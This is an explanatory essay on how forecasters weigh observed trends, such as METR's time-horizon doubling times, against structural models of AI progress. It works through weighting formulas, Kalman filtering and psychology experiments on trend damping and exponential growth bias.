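# How forecasters weigh recent precedents against structural models of AI progress

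## Precedents, structural models and schedules

People forecast AI progress from past outcomes, models of what drives progress, and dates that developers announce. Most forecasts mix these sources, and the mix matters because each source alone can give a date a year or more away from the others. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions about timing from the same data.

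A forecaster in January 2026 could have been asked when an AI system would complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a month of full-time work, or about 170 hours. The quickest way to answer is to extend the recent rate of progress. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could manage tasks of about 320 minutes, and that the figure for the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A month of work is about 32 times as long as 320 minutes, so reaching it would take five doublings, or 445 days. Counting from the model's release in November 2025, that would put month-long tasks in February 2027.

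Another forecaster might ask what was driving the rate. The essay *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total for long once it is a large part of that total. If, for illustration, the figure doubles twice more at the fast pace and then three times at the 196-day pace of 2019–2025, the answer moves to the end of 2027.

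Forecasters can also rely on the developer's own schedule. If a laboratory has said it will have such a system by the end of 2026, forecasters can use that date, with or without an allowance for delay.

A **precedent** is an outcome already observed that bears on the forecast, such as the 89-day doubling. A **structural model** derives the forecast from assumed causes and their parameters, as the argument about reinforcement learning does. A **planning schedule** is a completion date that the people running a project announce or assume. Schedules can reflect information that outsiders lack, since a developer knows what hardware it has ordered and how its unreleased models perform, but the people who set them also have reasons to name an early date. A **naive baseline** is a mechanical forecast that a forecaster's predictions must beat to add anything. It assumes either that nothing changes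 (the best system stays at 320 minutes) or that the current trend continues.

### The time horizon and its doubling time

The 320 minutes in the example is a *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which in its simplest form gives the chance of success on a task of human length *t* as

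P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length *t* at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon describes how difficult a task the system can do, not how long the system works, and agents usually finish well before a person would. A system with a two-hour horizon also does not have even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

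The *doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double. If a horizon of H₀ doubles every D days, it reaches H₁ after D × log₂(H₁/H₀) days. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The table applies METR's results to the question about month-long tasks, and its last two columns are calculated from the doubling times.

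| Period of the data | Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

So the same measurements give dates almost a year and a half apart, depending on where the forecaster starts the trend line. The choice of tasks also matters. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older suite and 131 days on the new one, because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

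Other sources of error matter less for the date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. In the example, that is about 1.2 doublings, or three and a half months at the fast pace.

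That check doesn't show whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that its testers have the background of a new hire but lack an experienced employee's knowledge of the project.

The record also has an upper limit. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. In January that suite had 228 tasks. Only 31 of them took eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. When a system solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to fit the curve reliably. The 16-hour limit means the suite can track only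 the first one and a half of the five doublings in the question about month-long tasks.

METR has since added harder material in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

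### A measured rate and a single case

A precedent can be a summary of many observations, such as a doubling time, or a single completed case, such as one model's score or a data centre that a company built in record time. The two kinds need separate treatment because they lead to different errors.

A single case is good evidence that something is possible but poor evidence of what usually happens. This is partly because one measurement is noisy, and partly because people pay attention to records, which are extreme by selection and tend to be followed by more ordinary cases. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an example. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. But METR's confidence interval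 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from no progress since GPT-5.2 to an elevenfold jump. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

A measured rate averages out much of that noise. But the causes behind the rate may change, which makes the earlier data misleading (a *structural break*), and a line fitted to several years of data will be slow to show the change. METR may have found such a break inside Anthropic. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI), Rodriguez describes METR's 11-week investigation, which had access to the company's internal data. The test scores of Anthropic's models began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR's best guess is that the company now improves its AI twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times),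 and that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI doing research work. Anthropic had most of the reasoning for the 80% figure redacted, so outsiders can't check it. If the break is real, almost all the data behind the January doubling times come from before it.

### The inside view and the outside view

The advice to consult precedents before reasoning about details comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished information about the particular case from information about how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely far too heavily on the particulars. They called one result the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own project will take even when they know that similar projects ran late.

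Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), called the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. Their example was a team in Israel that included Kahneman and was writing a school curriculum. Everyone on the team, including a curriculum expert, expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The expert had already known this when making the estimate. The project took eight years.

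The outside view in this sense relies on "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". This **reference class** is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the one in question. The method works best when the forecaster has many finished cases that closely resemble the current one, as the curriculum expert did.

In debates about AI, the term "outside view" has come to cover much more than reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed what he had heard people call the outside view, including using reference classes, extending a trend, averaging several methods by intuition, deferring to surveys or markets, shifting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and he complained that the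 other methods benefit undeservedly from the good reputation of reference classes. He also objected to the argument that forecasters must use the outside view because nobody has ever seen the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work). He thought this was backwards, since the method needs past cases and there are none.

Kokotajlo proposed dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the specific method instead. A reviewer of his essay on the forum LessWrong replied that people misuse plenty of good concepts, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own predictions. Another reader kept the terms but used them to distinguish reasoning from patterns (outside view) from reasoning about mechanisms (inside view). That distinction is useful for sorting arguments, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's complaint.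 A pattern based on one or two instances doesn't deserve the credibility of a reference class with fifty, and the label "outside view" doesn't show which of them a forecaster has.

### Choosing which trend to extend

Kokotajlo lists trend extrapolation as both an outside-view and an inside-view method. It counts as outside view when someone simply extends a trend, and as inside view when they also argue that the trend is the right one. But forecasters always have more than one trend to choose from, so their choice always relies on some argument, even if nobody states it.

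A forecast based on precedent depends on which record it extends. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents finished real research tasks at the company without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore still under four hours in October, when METR's tests had already put leading models at 12 hours or more. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the horizon at least doubled in seven months if the mix of tasks stayed comparable. Starting from about three hours, it would take six doublings to reach month-long tasks. At seven months per doubling, agents would reach them in spring 2030, three years later than at METR's fast rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most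 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters should prefer data of this kind, and that at 80% success the gap between real work and the benchmark projections widened from June to October.

Forecasters also choose the units in which they measure progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's figures, the best general models crossed most of that 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4o (about 5 minutes, May 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025). Part of the fast doubling since 2024 may therefore reflect how little difficulty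 rises in that range, which is a reason to expect slower doubling afterwards.

Forecasters also have to decide whether to extend the rate of progress or the change in that rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 89 days, then five doublings take 364 days instead of 445, and any number of doublings fits within 890 days. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), points out that small changes in how fast things accelerate can make dramatic differences to when they happen. METR tested a hyperbolic curve, the kind that such shrinking intervals produce, on models up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better. It also set aside curves that level off, since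 it had seen no slowdown. But the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so the data could not have shown whether a slowdown was coming.

Structural models also rely on precedents. Sarma and colleagues treat trend extrapolation and models based on computing power as separate methods, yet they describe the compute-based models as projecting from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. The two methods differ in degree, by how many assumptions the forecaster needs to get from the observations to a date, and whether the forecaster has written those assumptions down so that others can test them.

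## How much weight a precedent should get in principle

When a structural model and a measured rate disagree, a forecaster can take a weighted average of the two. The standard statistical rule gives more weight to whichever estimate is likely to be closer to the future rate. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) gives a version of this rule for extending a noisy series. If forecasters are unsure how steep the trend is, they minimise their expected error by averaging the observed trend with the typical trend of comparable series. The same reasoning applies when the other estimate comes from a structural model.

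### Deriving the weight

Suppose the forecaster wants to know how many times a year an AI capability will double over the next few years. The model gives one estimate, m, and the record gives another, r. The forecaster measures how wrong each estimate is likely to be by its *variance*, the average squared error. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it has the same units as the estimates.

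The model's variance, M, includes error from wrong parameter values, such as a mistaken figure for the growth of computing power, and error from wrong assumptions about what drives progress, which is harder to quantify.

The precedent's sampling variance, P, is the error in measuring the past rate. It is large when observations are few or noisy.

The transfer variance, T, accounts for how the future case may differ from the past one. Even a forecaster who knew the past rate exactly would not know the future rate, because the causes of the rate can change.

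The record can therefore miss the future rate for two separate reasons, and if these are unrelated its total variance is P + T. Let w be the weight on the record, so that the forecast is w × r + (1 − w) × m. If the model's errors are also unrelated to the record's, the variance of the forecast is

w²(P + T) + (1 − w)²M

Raising w increases the first term and shrinks the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which means that 2w(P + T) = 2(1 − w)M. Solving for w gives

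w = M / (M + P + T)

The precedent deserves more weight when the model is unreliable (large M), and less when the record is noisy (large P) or the future may not resemble the past (large T). The combined forecast has a variance of M(P + T) / (M + P + T), which is smaller than the variance of either estimate alone.

The rule assumes that neither estimate is consistently too high or too low. A forecaster could include a developer's schedule in the average as a third estimate, weighting each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. But the forecaster would first have to add the usual delay to the schedule, because averaging reduces a consistent bias without removing it.

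### A worked example

Take a model that expects 2 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a record that shows 4 doublings a year. These are invented figures, but the rates are close to METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days. Let the record's sampling error have a standard deviation of 0.5 and its transfer error one of 0.6. Squaring the standard deviations gives M = 0.64, P = 0.25 and T = 0.36, so

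w = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.25 + 0.36) = 0.51

The combined forecast is about 3 doublings a year, or 8-fold growth, compared with 4-fold for the model alone and 16-fold for the record alone. Its standard deviation is 0.56 doublings, so if the errors follow a bell curve, growth has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 5.5-fold and 12-fold a year.

The forecaster should average the doublings, not the growth factors. Applying the same weights to 4-fold and 16-fold growth would give about 10-fold, because the larger number dominates. Errors in growth tend to be roughly symmetrical when measured in doublings, as the rule requires.

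More data would have a limited effect because it wouldn't remove the transfer error. If METR or anyone else measured the past rate perfectly, P would fall to zero, but the weight on the record would rise only from 0.51 to 0.64.

A single striking result gets very little weight. With Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled in two months, a rate of 6 doublings a year. If METR's range of 5 to 66 hours is a 95% interval, the standard deviation of the horizon is about 0.95 doublings. Scaling two months of change to a year multiplies that error by six, to 5.7 doublings a year, before allowing for error in the earlier model's score. With M and T as before, the jump gets a weight of about 0.02, which moves the forecast from 2 doublings a year to 2.08.

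The result also depends on how much the forecaster trusts the model. Someone who allows for errors in the parameters, but not for the chance that the model has the wrong causes, will set M too low. If the true standard deviation is 0.8 and they use 0.4, the weight on the record falls to 0.21 and the forecast to 2.4 doublings. Even a forecaster who has read the record carefully can make this mistake. It is one cause of **precedent neglect**, which means giving observed outcomes less weight than their reliability and relevance justify.

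### Allowing for a structural break

A forecaster who suspects a structural break should raise T. The table repeats the example, changing only the standard deviation of the transfer error. Its last column shows how long five doublings would take, enough to get from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to month-long tasks.

| Transfer error (doublings a year) | Weight on the record | Combined forecast (doublings a year) | Growth per year | Time for five doublings |
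|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 3.4 | 11-fold | 17 months |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 3.0 | 8-fold | 20 months |
| 1.0 | 0.34 | 2.7 | 6-fold | 22 months |
| 2.0 | 0.13 | 2.3 | 5-fold | 27 months |

A forecaster who strongly suspects a break in the trend should still give the past record some weight. They would have to believe that the past rate carries no information about the next one to ignore it altogether.

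Forecasters are often unsure whether a break has happened. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a break that raises the transfer error from 0.6 to 2.0. A gap of two doublings between the model and the record is about 1.7 times as likely after such a break as without one, so observing that gap raises the chance of a break to about 42%. Averaging the two forecasts (2.3 with a break and 3.0 without) by their chances gives 2.7 doublings a year.

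Raising T treats a speed-up and a slowdown as equally likely. A forecaster who has a reason to expect one of them should first adjust the precedent's estimate in that direction and then weight it. If the argument about reinforcement learning implies one fewer doubling a year than in the past, the record's estimate becomes 3, and the combined forecast falls to 2.5.

A break can also undermine the model. If progress at Anthropic has sped up, as METR believes, a structural model estimated before the change would be out of date too. The forecaster should then raise M along with T, because shifting weight from the record to the model would mean relying on another outdated estimate.

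### Counting the same data twice

The formula assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the record's. This assumption fails when forecasters have fitted the model to the record, because the model's estimate then already reflects the precedent, and averaging it with the record counts the precedent twice.

Suppose a forecaster in the example combines the model and the record, gets 3.0 doublings a year, and calls the result an updated model. A colleague then averages the updated model with the same record. The formula now gives the record a weight of 0.34 and produces 3.35 doublings, or 10-fold growth a year. The standard deviation appears to fall from 0.56 to 0.45, but only because the record has been counted twice.

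Partial overlap is more common. A compute-based model may take its growth in training computation from one set of data and its link between computation and capability from another, and only the second may overlap with the record of capabilities. If C is the covariance of the two errors (how far they tend to go wrong together), the best weight is

w = (M − C) / (M + P + T − 2C)

With a correlation of 0.5 in the example, the weight rises only from 0.51 to 0.52, but the standard deviation of the combined forecast rises from 0.56 to 0.68. So when the model and the record are about equally reliable, overlooking the correlation mainly makes the forecaster too confident.

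The same caution applies to precedents that overlap. METR's doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 come largely from the same models, so they are not two independent observations of fast progress.

### When the rate drifts

So far we have taken a single rate from the past. In practice, new measurements keep arriving, and the underlying rate may be changing gradually. Engineers handle this kind of problem with the *Kalman filter*, which reapplies the weighting rule with each new measurement.

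Let V be the variance of the forecaster's current estimate of the rate. Before the next measurement the true rate drifts by an unknown amount with variance Q, so the estimate's variance grows to V + Q. The measurement has its own error, with variance R. The new estimate is

old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate), where K = (V + Q) / (V + Q + R)

K is the *Kalman gain*, the fraction of the gap between the new measurement and the old estimate that the forecaster should add to the old estimate. It has the same form as w, with the old estimate replacing the model. After the update, the variance falls to (1 − K)(V + Q), and the forecaster repeats the steps with the next measurement.

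If the rate never drifts, Q is zero and measurements of equal quality get equal weight, so the tenth gets a tenth of the total. If the rate does drift, the gain settles at a level that depends on the size of the drift relative to the noise. Suppose each year brings one measurement with a standard error of 0.5 doublings. If the rate typically drifts by 0.1 doublings a year, the gain settles at 0.18, and the latest three measurements together get 45% of the weight. If it drifts by 0.5, the gain settles at 0.62, and the latest three get 94%. A forecaster who expected 2 doublings a year and then measured 4 would raise the estimate to about 2.4 with the smaller drift and 3.2 with the larger.

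Readers of METR's tables can choose when the trend line starts. Starting it in 2024 gives all earlier data no weight and all data since then equal weight. A filter instead reduces the weight of observations gradually as they age. With either method, relying more on recent data makes the estimate respond sooner to a change but leaves fewer measurements to average out the noise.

Drift also makes precedents less useful for distant forecasts. A rate that drifts by 0.3 doublings a year will typically be 0.6 away from its starting point after four years, the same as the transfer error in the example. After ten years it will typically be 0.95 away, which lowers the weight on the record from 0.51 to 0.36 if the structural model is as reliable at ten years as at four. Few structural models are, so the weight should fall less in practice.

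### People respond to the signal more than its reliability

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) tested how closely people's judgments follow rules of this kind when they have to notice that a process has changed. A computer drew red and blue balls from an urn that held mostly red ones, and at some point it might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. After each draw, people estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

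The correct answer depends on the balls and on two features of the set-up. One is how different the urns are, which determines how strong the evidence from a blue ball is. The other is how often switches happen. Massey and Wu varied both features and displayed the true figures on the screen throughout. They predicted that people would attend to the balls and adjust too little for the set-up, which they called *system neglect*. This would produce relatively more underreaction where switches are frequent and signals precise, and relatively more overreaction where switches are rare and signals noisy. In Kalman filter terms, people would use much the same gain in every condition.

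The idea builds on earlier work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who found that people give too much weight to how extreme the evidence looks and too little to how much of it there is. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails by 70 to 30. Getting 32 heads in 60 tosses is stronger evidence that it favours heads than getting 4 heads in 5, though it seems less convincing. The odds that the coin favours heads depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference is 4 after the 60 tosses, which gives odds of about 30 to 1, and 3 after the 5 tosses, which gives about 13 to 1.

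The first experiment had 40 participants from the University of Chicago, each of whom judged 18 sequences of ten balls. In the least stable and most precise condition, the chance of a switch was 20% per draw and a blue ball was nine times as likely to come from the new urn. A blue ball should have raised the estimate by 23 percentage points in that condition, but the typical participant raised it by 12. In the most stable and noisiest condition, the chance of a switch was 2% and a blue ball was only 1.5 times as likely to come from the new urn. The estimate should have risen by 5.6 points, but the typical participant raised it by 2.2. Participants reacted too little in 11 of the 12 conditions, including these two.

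Those figures support system neglect only when the shortfall is measured in points. Measured as a share of the correct response, it was larger in the stable, noisy condition. Massey and Wu's statistical model, fitted to all the answers, provides stronger evidence. In that model, participants treated a ball that favored the new urn by 9 to 1 as if it favored it by about 5.5 to 1, and treated odds of 1.5 to 1 as about 2 to 1. They also responded too strongly to rare switches and too weakly to frequent ones.

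In a second experiment, with 32 students, Massey and Wu chose the sequences so that the true probability of a switch was about 40%, 50% or 60% in every set-up. People who understood the set-up would therefore have given similar estimates across conditions. Instead, participants' estimates were too high in stable, noisy conditions and too low in unstable, precise ones. Random error could not easily have produced this pattern, which 29 of the 32 showed in most comparisons.

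In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball for 9 cents per correct guess. In the most stable and noisy condition, they first bet on blue when the true chance that the urn had changed was 11% on average. In the least stable and most precise condition, they waited until it was 90%. Evidence builds up quickly in the second condition, which partly explains the 90% but not the 11%. A single blue ball at the start raises the true chance there from 20% to about 70%, so even a perfect forecaster would go straight past 50%.

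Overall, participants in the third experiment changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, whereas those in the first revised their estimates too little. So system neglect describes which situations push people toward overreacting or underreacting, not which they will do on average. People tend to overrate evidence like a jump on a noisy benchmark during a steady trend, and to underrate evidence like a well-measured change in a field where the pace often shifts.

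People also misjudge the noise when asked about it directly. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, 350 MBA students extended series that differed in trend and randomness, and their confidence intervals varied too little with the randomness of the series. A forecaster with the same tendency would underestimate P for a noisy record and overestimate it for a clean one.

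### Underestimating exponential growth

The urn experiments concern how much to update. People also often underestimate how large a quantity will become, even when they accept its growth rate. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend a series that grew by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, each year. The series would have reached about 22,000 by its tenth year, but 90 per cent of participants gave less than half of that.

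Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people extended the series as if it were growing at a constant rate, but with an exponent typically less than a fifth of the true one, according to a summary in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. Someone making this error with a quantity that doubles every year would project growth of at most about 15% a year. Showing people more of the series doesn't help, as that paper's title indicates, although more data should reduce P in the weighting rule.

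People also make this error, now called *exponential growth bias*, about real events. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over that period by 46% on average. This growth had already happened, so a belief that it would soon slow down can't explain the error.

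The size of the bias depends heavily on how the growth is presented. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an experiment in which some participants were told that infections were growing by 26% a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The correct answer was close to a million cases. The median answer was 15,000 among people given the daily rate and 256,000 among those given the doubling time. With slower growth of 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days, the correct answer was about 13,000 and the medians were 5,000 and 15,000 respectively.

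The chart's scale also affects predictions. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people underestimated most when the chart had a linear scale and the epidemic was at an advanced stage, while some predictions from logarithmic charts were close to the correct values. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is much easier to continue. People also do better with series that decrease exponentially. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, using decreasing series reduced the error considerably, but still only about a quarter of those who worked with numbers gave statistically correct answers.

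### Trend damping as a possible adaptation

People also flatten trends that aren't exponential. When they extend a rising series by eye, they usually put the next points below the trend line, and when they extend a falling one, they usually put them above it. Psychologists call this *trend damping* and used to think it happened because people start from the last data point and adjust too little.

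Harvey and Reimers tested that explanation in three online experiments. In the first, participants saw charts of 50 sales figures, marked where they expected the next eight to fall, and then saw the actual values. The analysis covered 662 people after outliers were removed. They damped most of the steep trends but made the flattest ones too steep. Insufficient adjustment can't explain the second error, because those forecasts moved too far from the last point.

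Participants also extended the same curve higher if the other charts they saw were steep than if they were shallow. A second experiment, which used straight lines and paid participants for accuracy, gave the same result, so carelessness was not the cause. This fits the idea that people average the trend in front of them with a typical trend from experience, and give the typical trend more weight when the chart is noisy. The typical trend corresponds to the model in the weighting rule.

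The third experiment tested whether the effect came only from the mixture of charts. Each participant saw a single series, so no earlier chart could influence the forecast. The 965 people who remained after exclusions still damped straight and accelerating trends and made slowing trends a little too steep. They seem to have had an idea of a typical trend before the experiment began.

Harvey and Reimers argue that trend damping, or expecting a steep rise to slow down, is a sensible adaptation. Populations, tumours and the spread of technologies tend to grow quickly at first and then level off as they run short of resources, so the expectation is often right. They cite tests of statistical forecasting methods on 1,001 real series, in which damping the trend improved longer-range forecasts, and a later comparison on 3,003 series that found the same. Damping counts as an error in the laboratory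 because the experimenters' artificial trends continue indefinitely.

Local experience can shape which trends people consider typical. In an earlier study, Gideon Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from figures that rose exponentially. The Israelis flattened the trend much less than the Canadians did, which Keren attributed to their having lived through higher inflation.

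The adaptation argument is a convincing explanation of why people moderately damp a trend whose future is uncertain. It also weakens some of the evidence for exponential growth bias, since people asked to continue a series to its tenth year might reasonably doubt that the growth will last. But it can't explain why people gave such different answers when the same infection rate was stated as a percentage and as a doubling time, because their views about whether epidemics level off should have affected both answers equally. So forecasts fall short partly because people are cautious, which may prove justified, and partly because they fail to work out what the growth rate implies.

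### Applying the experiments to AI forecasts

Massey and Wu could say who overreacted because they knew the chance of a switch and the contents of both urns. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for AI progress. Forecasters have to estimate M, P, T and Q from a few years of data and their own judgment, and reasonable people can choose values that give quite different weights. They can use the formula to work out what someone must believe for a forecast to make sense, but not to prove those beliefs wrong.

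The urns could also change only once, to an alternative that participants could see in advance, while the pace of AI progress could change several times, and to a rate that nobody has considered. Some participants learned the outcome within minutes, but someone forecasting the arrival of month-long tasks may wait years. Massey and Wu found that feedback improved judgments mainly early in the session and did not eliminate system neglect, so there is little reason to expect that AI forecasters, who get slower feedback, have learned to avoid it.

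Exponential growth bias probably matters less among specialists than in the general public. METR reports doubling times and many charts of AI progress use logarithmic scales, and ordinary people made smaller errors when growth was presented in these ways. A forecaster can also calculate five doublings exactly. But Cordes, Foltice and Langer's *Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes arithmetic errors from conceptual errors, which a calculator can't fix, and found that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their answers. A forecaster may calculate a 32-fold increase correctly and still underestimate what it would mean for the economy or for AI research.

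Trend damping is the hardest to apply to AI, because whether it helps depends on the reference class. If AI capabilities behave like most growing quantities, damping a fast trend improves the forecast, especially several years ahead. But a forecaster needs some idea of where the limit is, and the early part of a curve that levels off gives little information about that. People who have followed AI through years of rapid growth may damp less than newcomers do, like Keren's Israelis, who were used to inflation. The experiments don't show which group judges better what is typical, since inflation can also fall after people get used to it.

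Finally, the people in these studies had little at stake and mostly knew nothing about what had produced the series. AI forecasters have detailed theories, and some have jobs or investments that depend on the outcome. Massey and Wu suggest that people with a stake in the status quo may be slower to accept a change than those who would profit from it. In Harvey and Reimers's third experiment, even neutral participants leaned towards good news, making higher forecasts when the chart was labelled as profits than when it was labelled as losses. The difference was only about 2.5 pixels on a chart where the series spanned 300, but it might be larger among people with a stake in the outcome.

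## How neglect of precedents is detected

The correct weight for a precedent in AI is unknown, so researchers have to infer neglect from forecasts and later events. Several tests can help, but each can give a false positive, so a convincing case needs more than one.

### Comparing forecasts with naive baselines

The simplest test compares forecasters' errors with those of mechanical baselines, such as "no change" or a continued trend. It needs questions that have resolved, and baselines that use only the data forecasters had at the time. Suppose the best time horizon is 2 hours and a forecaster predicts 3 hours in a year's time. The current trend would give 5 hours, and the outcome is 6. Measured in doublings, the forecaster missed by 1.0, the "no change" baseline by 1.6 and the trend by 0.3. Neglect would produce this pattern, with the forecast between the two baselines and the outcome close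 to the trend or beyond it.

If forecasters give probabilities, the baseline needs them too. An analyst can get these from how far the same rule missed in earlier years.

A forecaster can be less accurate than trend extrapolation without having neglected the trend. As long as the trend continues, extrapolation will beat everyone who allowed for a slowdown, including people who judged its probability correctly. Someone who correctly sees a 40% chance of a slowdown will look too cautious 60% of the time. Comparing forecasters with extrapolation is therefore informative only if the sample includes periods in which trends changed.

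The analyst also has to choose the trend, and anyone who scores forecasts later can pick whichever of METR's doubling times came closest to the outcome. In the example, the outcome exceeded the trend, so a forecast based entirely on the precedent would still have been too low.

### Working out the implied weight

The **implied weight** is the weight on the precedent that would reproduce the forecast someone actually gave. If f is the forecast, r the precedent's estimate and m the estimate the forecaster would otherwise have used, then

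w = (f − m) / (r − m)

A weight of 1 means the forecaster adopted the precedent, and 0 means they gave it no weight. A negative weight means the forecast and the precedent are on opposite sides of m. An analyst can calculate the weight on the day of the forecast because it doesn't depend on the outcome.

The numbers in this example come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, every month. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would achieve by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours.

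There were 255 days left in the year. At 207 days per doubling, roughly the rate since 2019 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon would reach 1.5 × 2^(255/207), or about 3.5 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the rate METR measured since 2023, it would reach about 5.8 hours. In the table, m is the slower rate and r is the faster one, with growth measured in doublings.

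| Source of the forecast | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doublings from 1.5 hours | Implied weight on the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131-day doubling | 5.8 hours | 1.95 | 1 |
| 207-day doubling | 3.5 hours | 1.23 | 0 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 3.5 hours | 1.22 | −0.01 |
| Experts (median) | 3.4 hours | 1.18 | −0.07 |
| Public (median) | 3 hours | 1.00 | −0.32 |

The experts and superforecasters predicted almost exactly what someone who ignored the faster rate would have predicted. Todd (2026), a panel member, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he predicted 6 hours, which implies a weight of about 1.07 if he started from the same baseline. He was more cautious in early 2025, when his forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

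The result depends on which starting point the analyst assumes the forecaster used. A forecaster who started from "no change" would have needed a weight of 0.61 on the faster rate to arrive at 3.4 hours. Analysts can't tell from the medians which starting point the experts used, or whether they thought in terms of trends at all.

The slower rate is also a precedent. A forecaster who believed that the rate had been constant since 2019 would be right to give the years since 2023 no extra weight, because the long record already includes them. An implied weight of zero therefore amounts to treating the speed-up as noise, which was hard to defend by April 2026 but isn't the same as ignoring the record.

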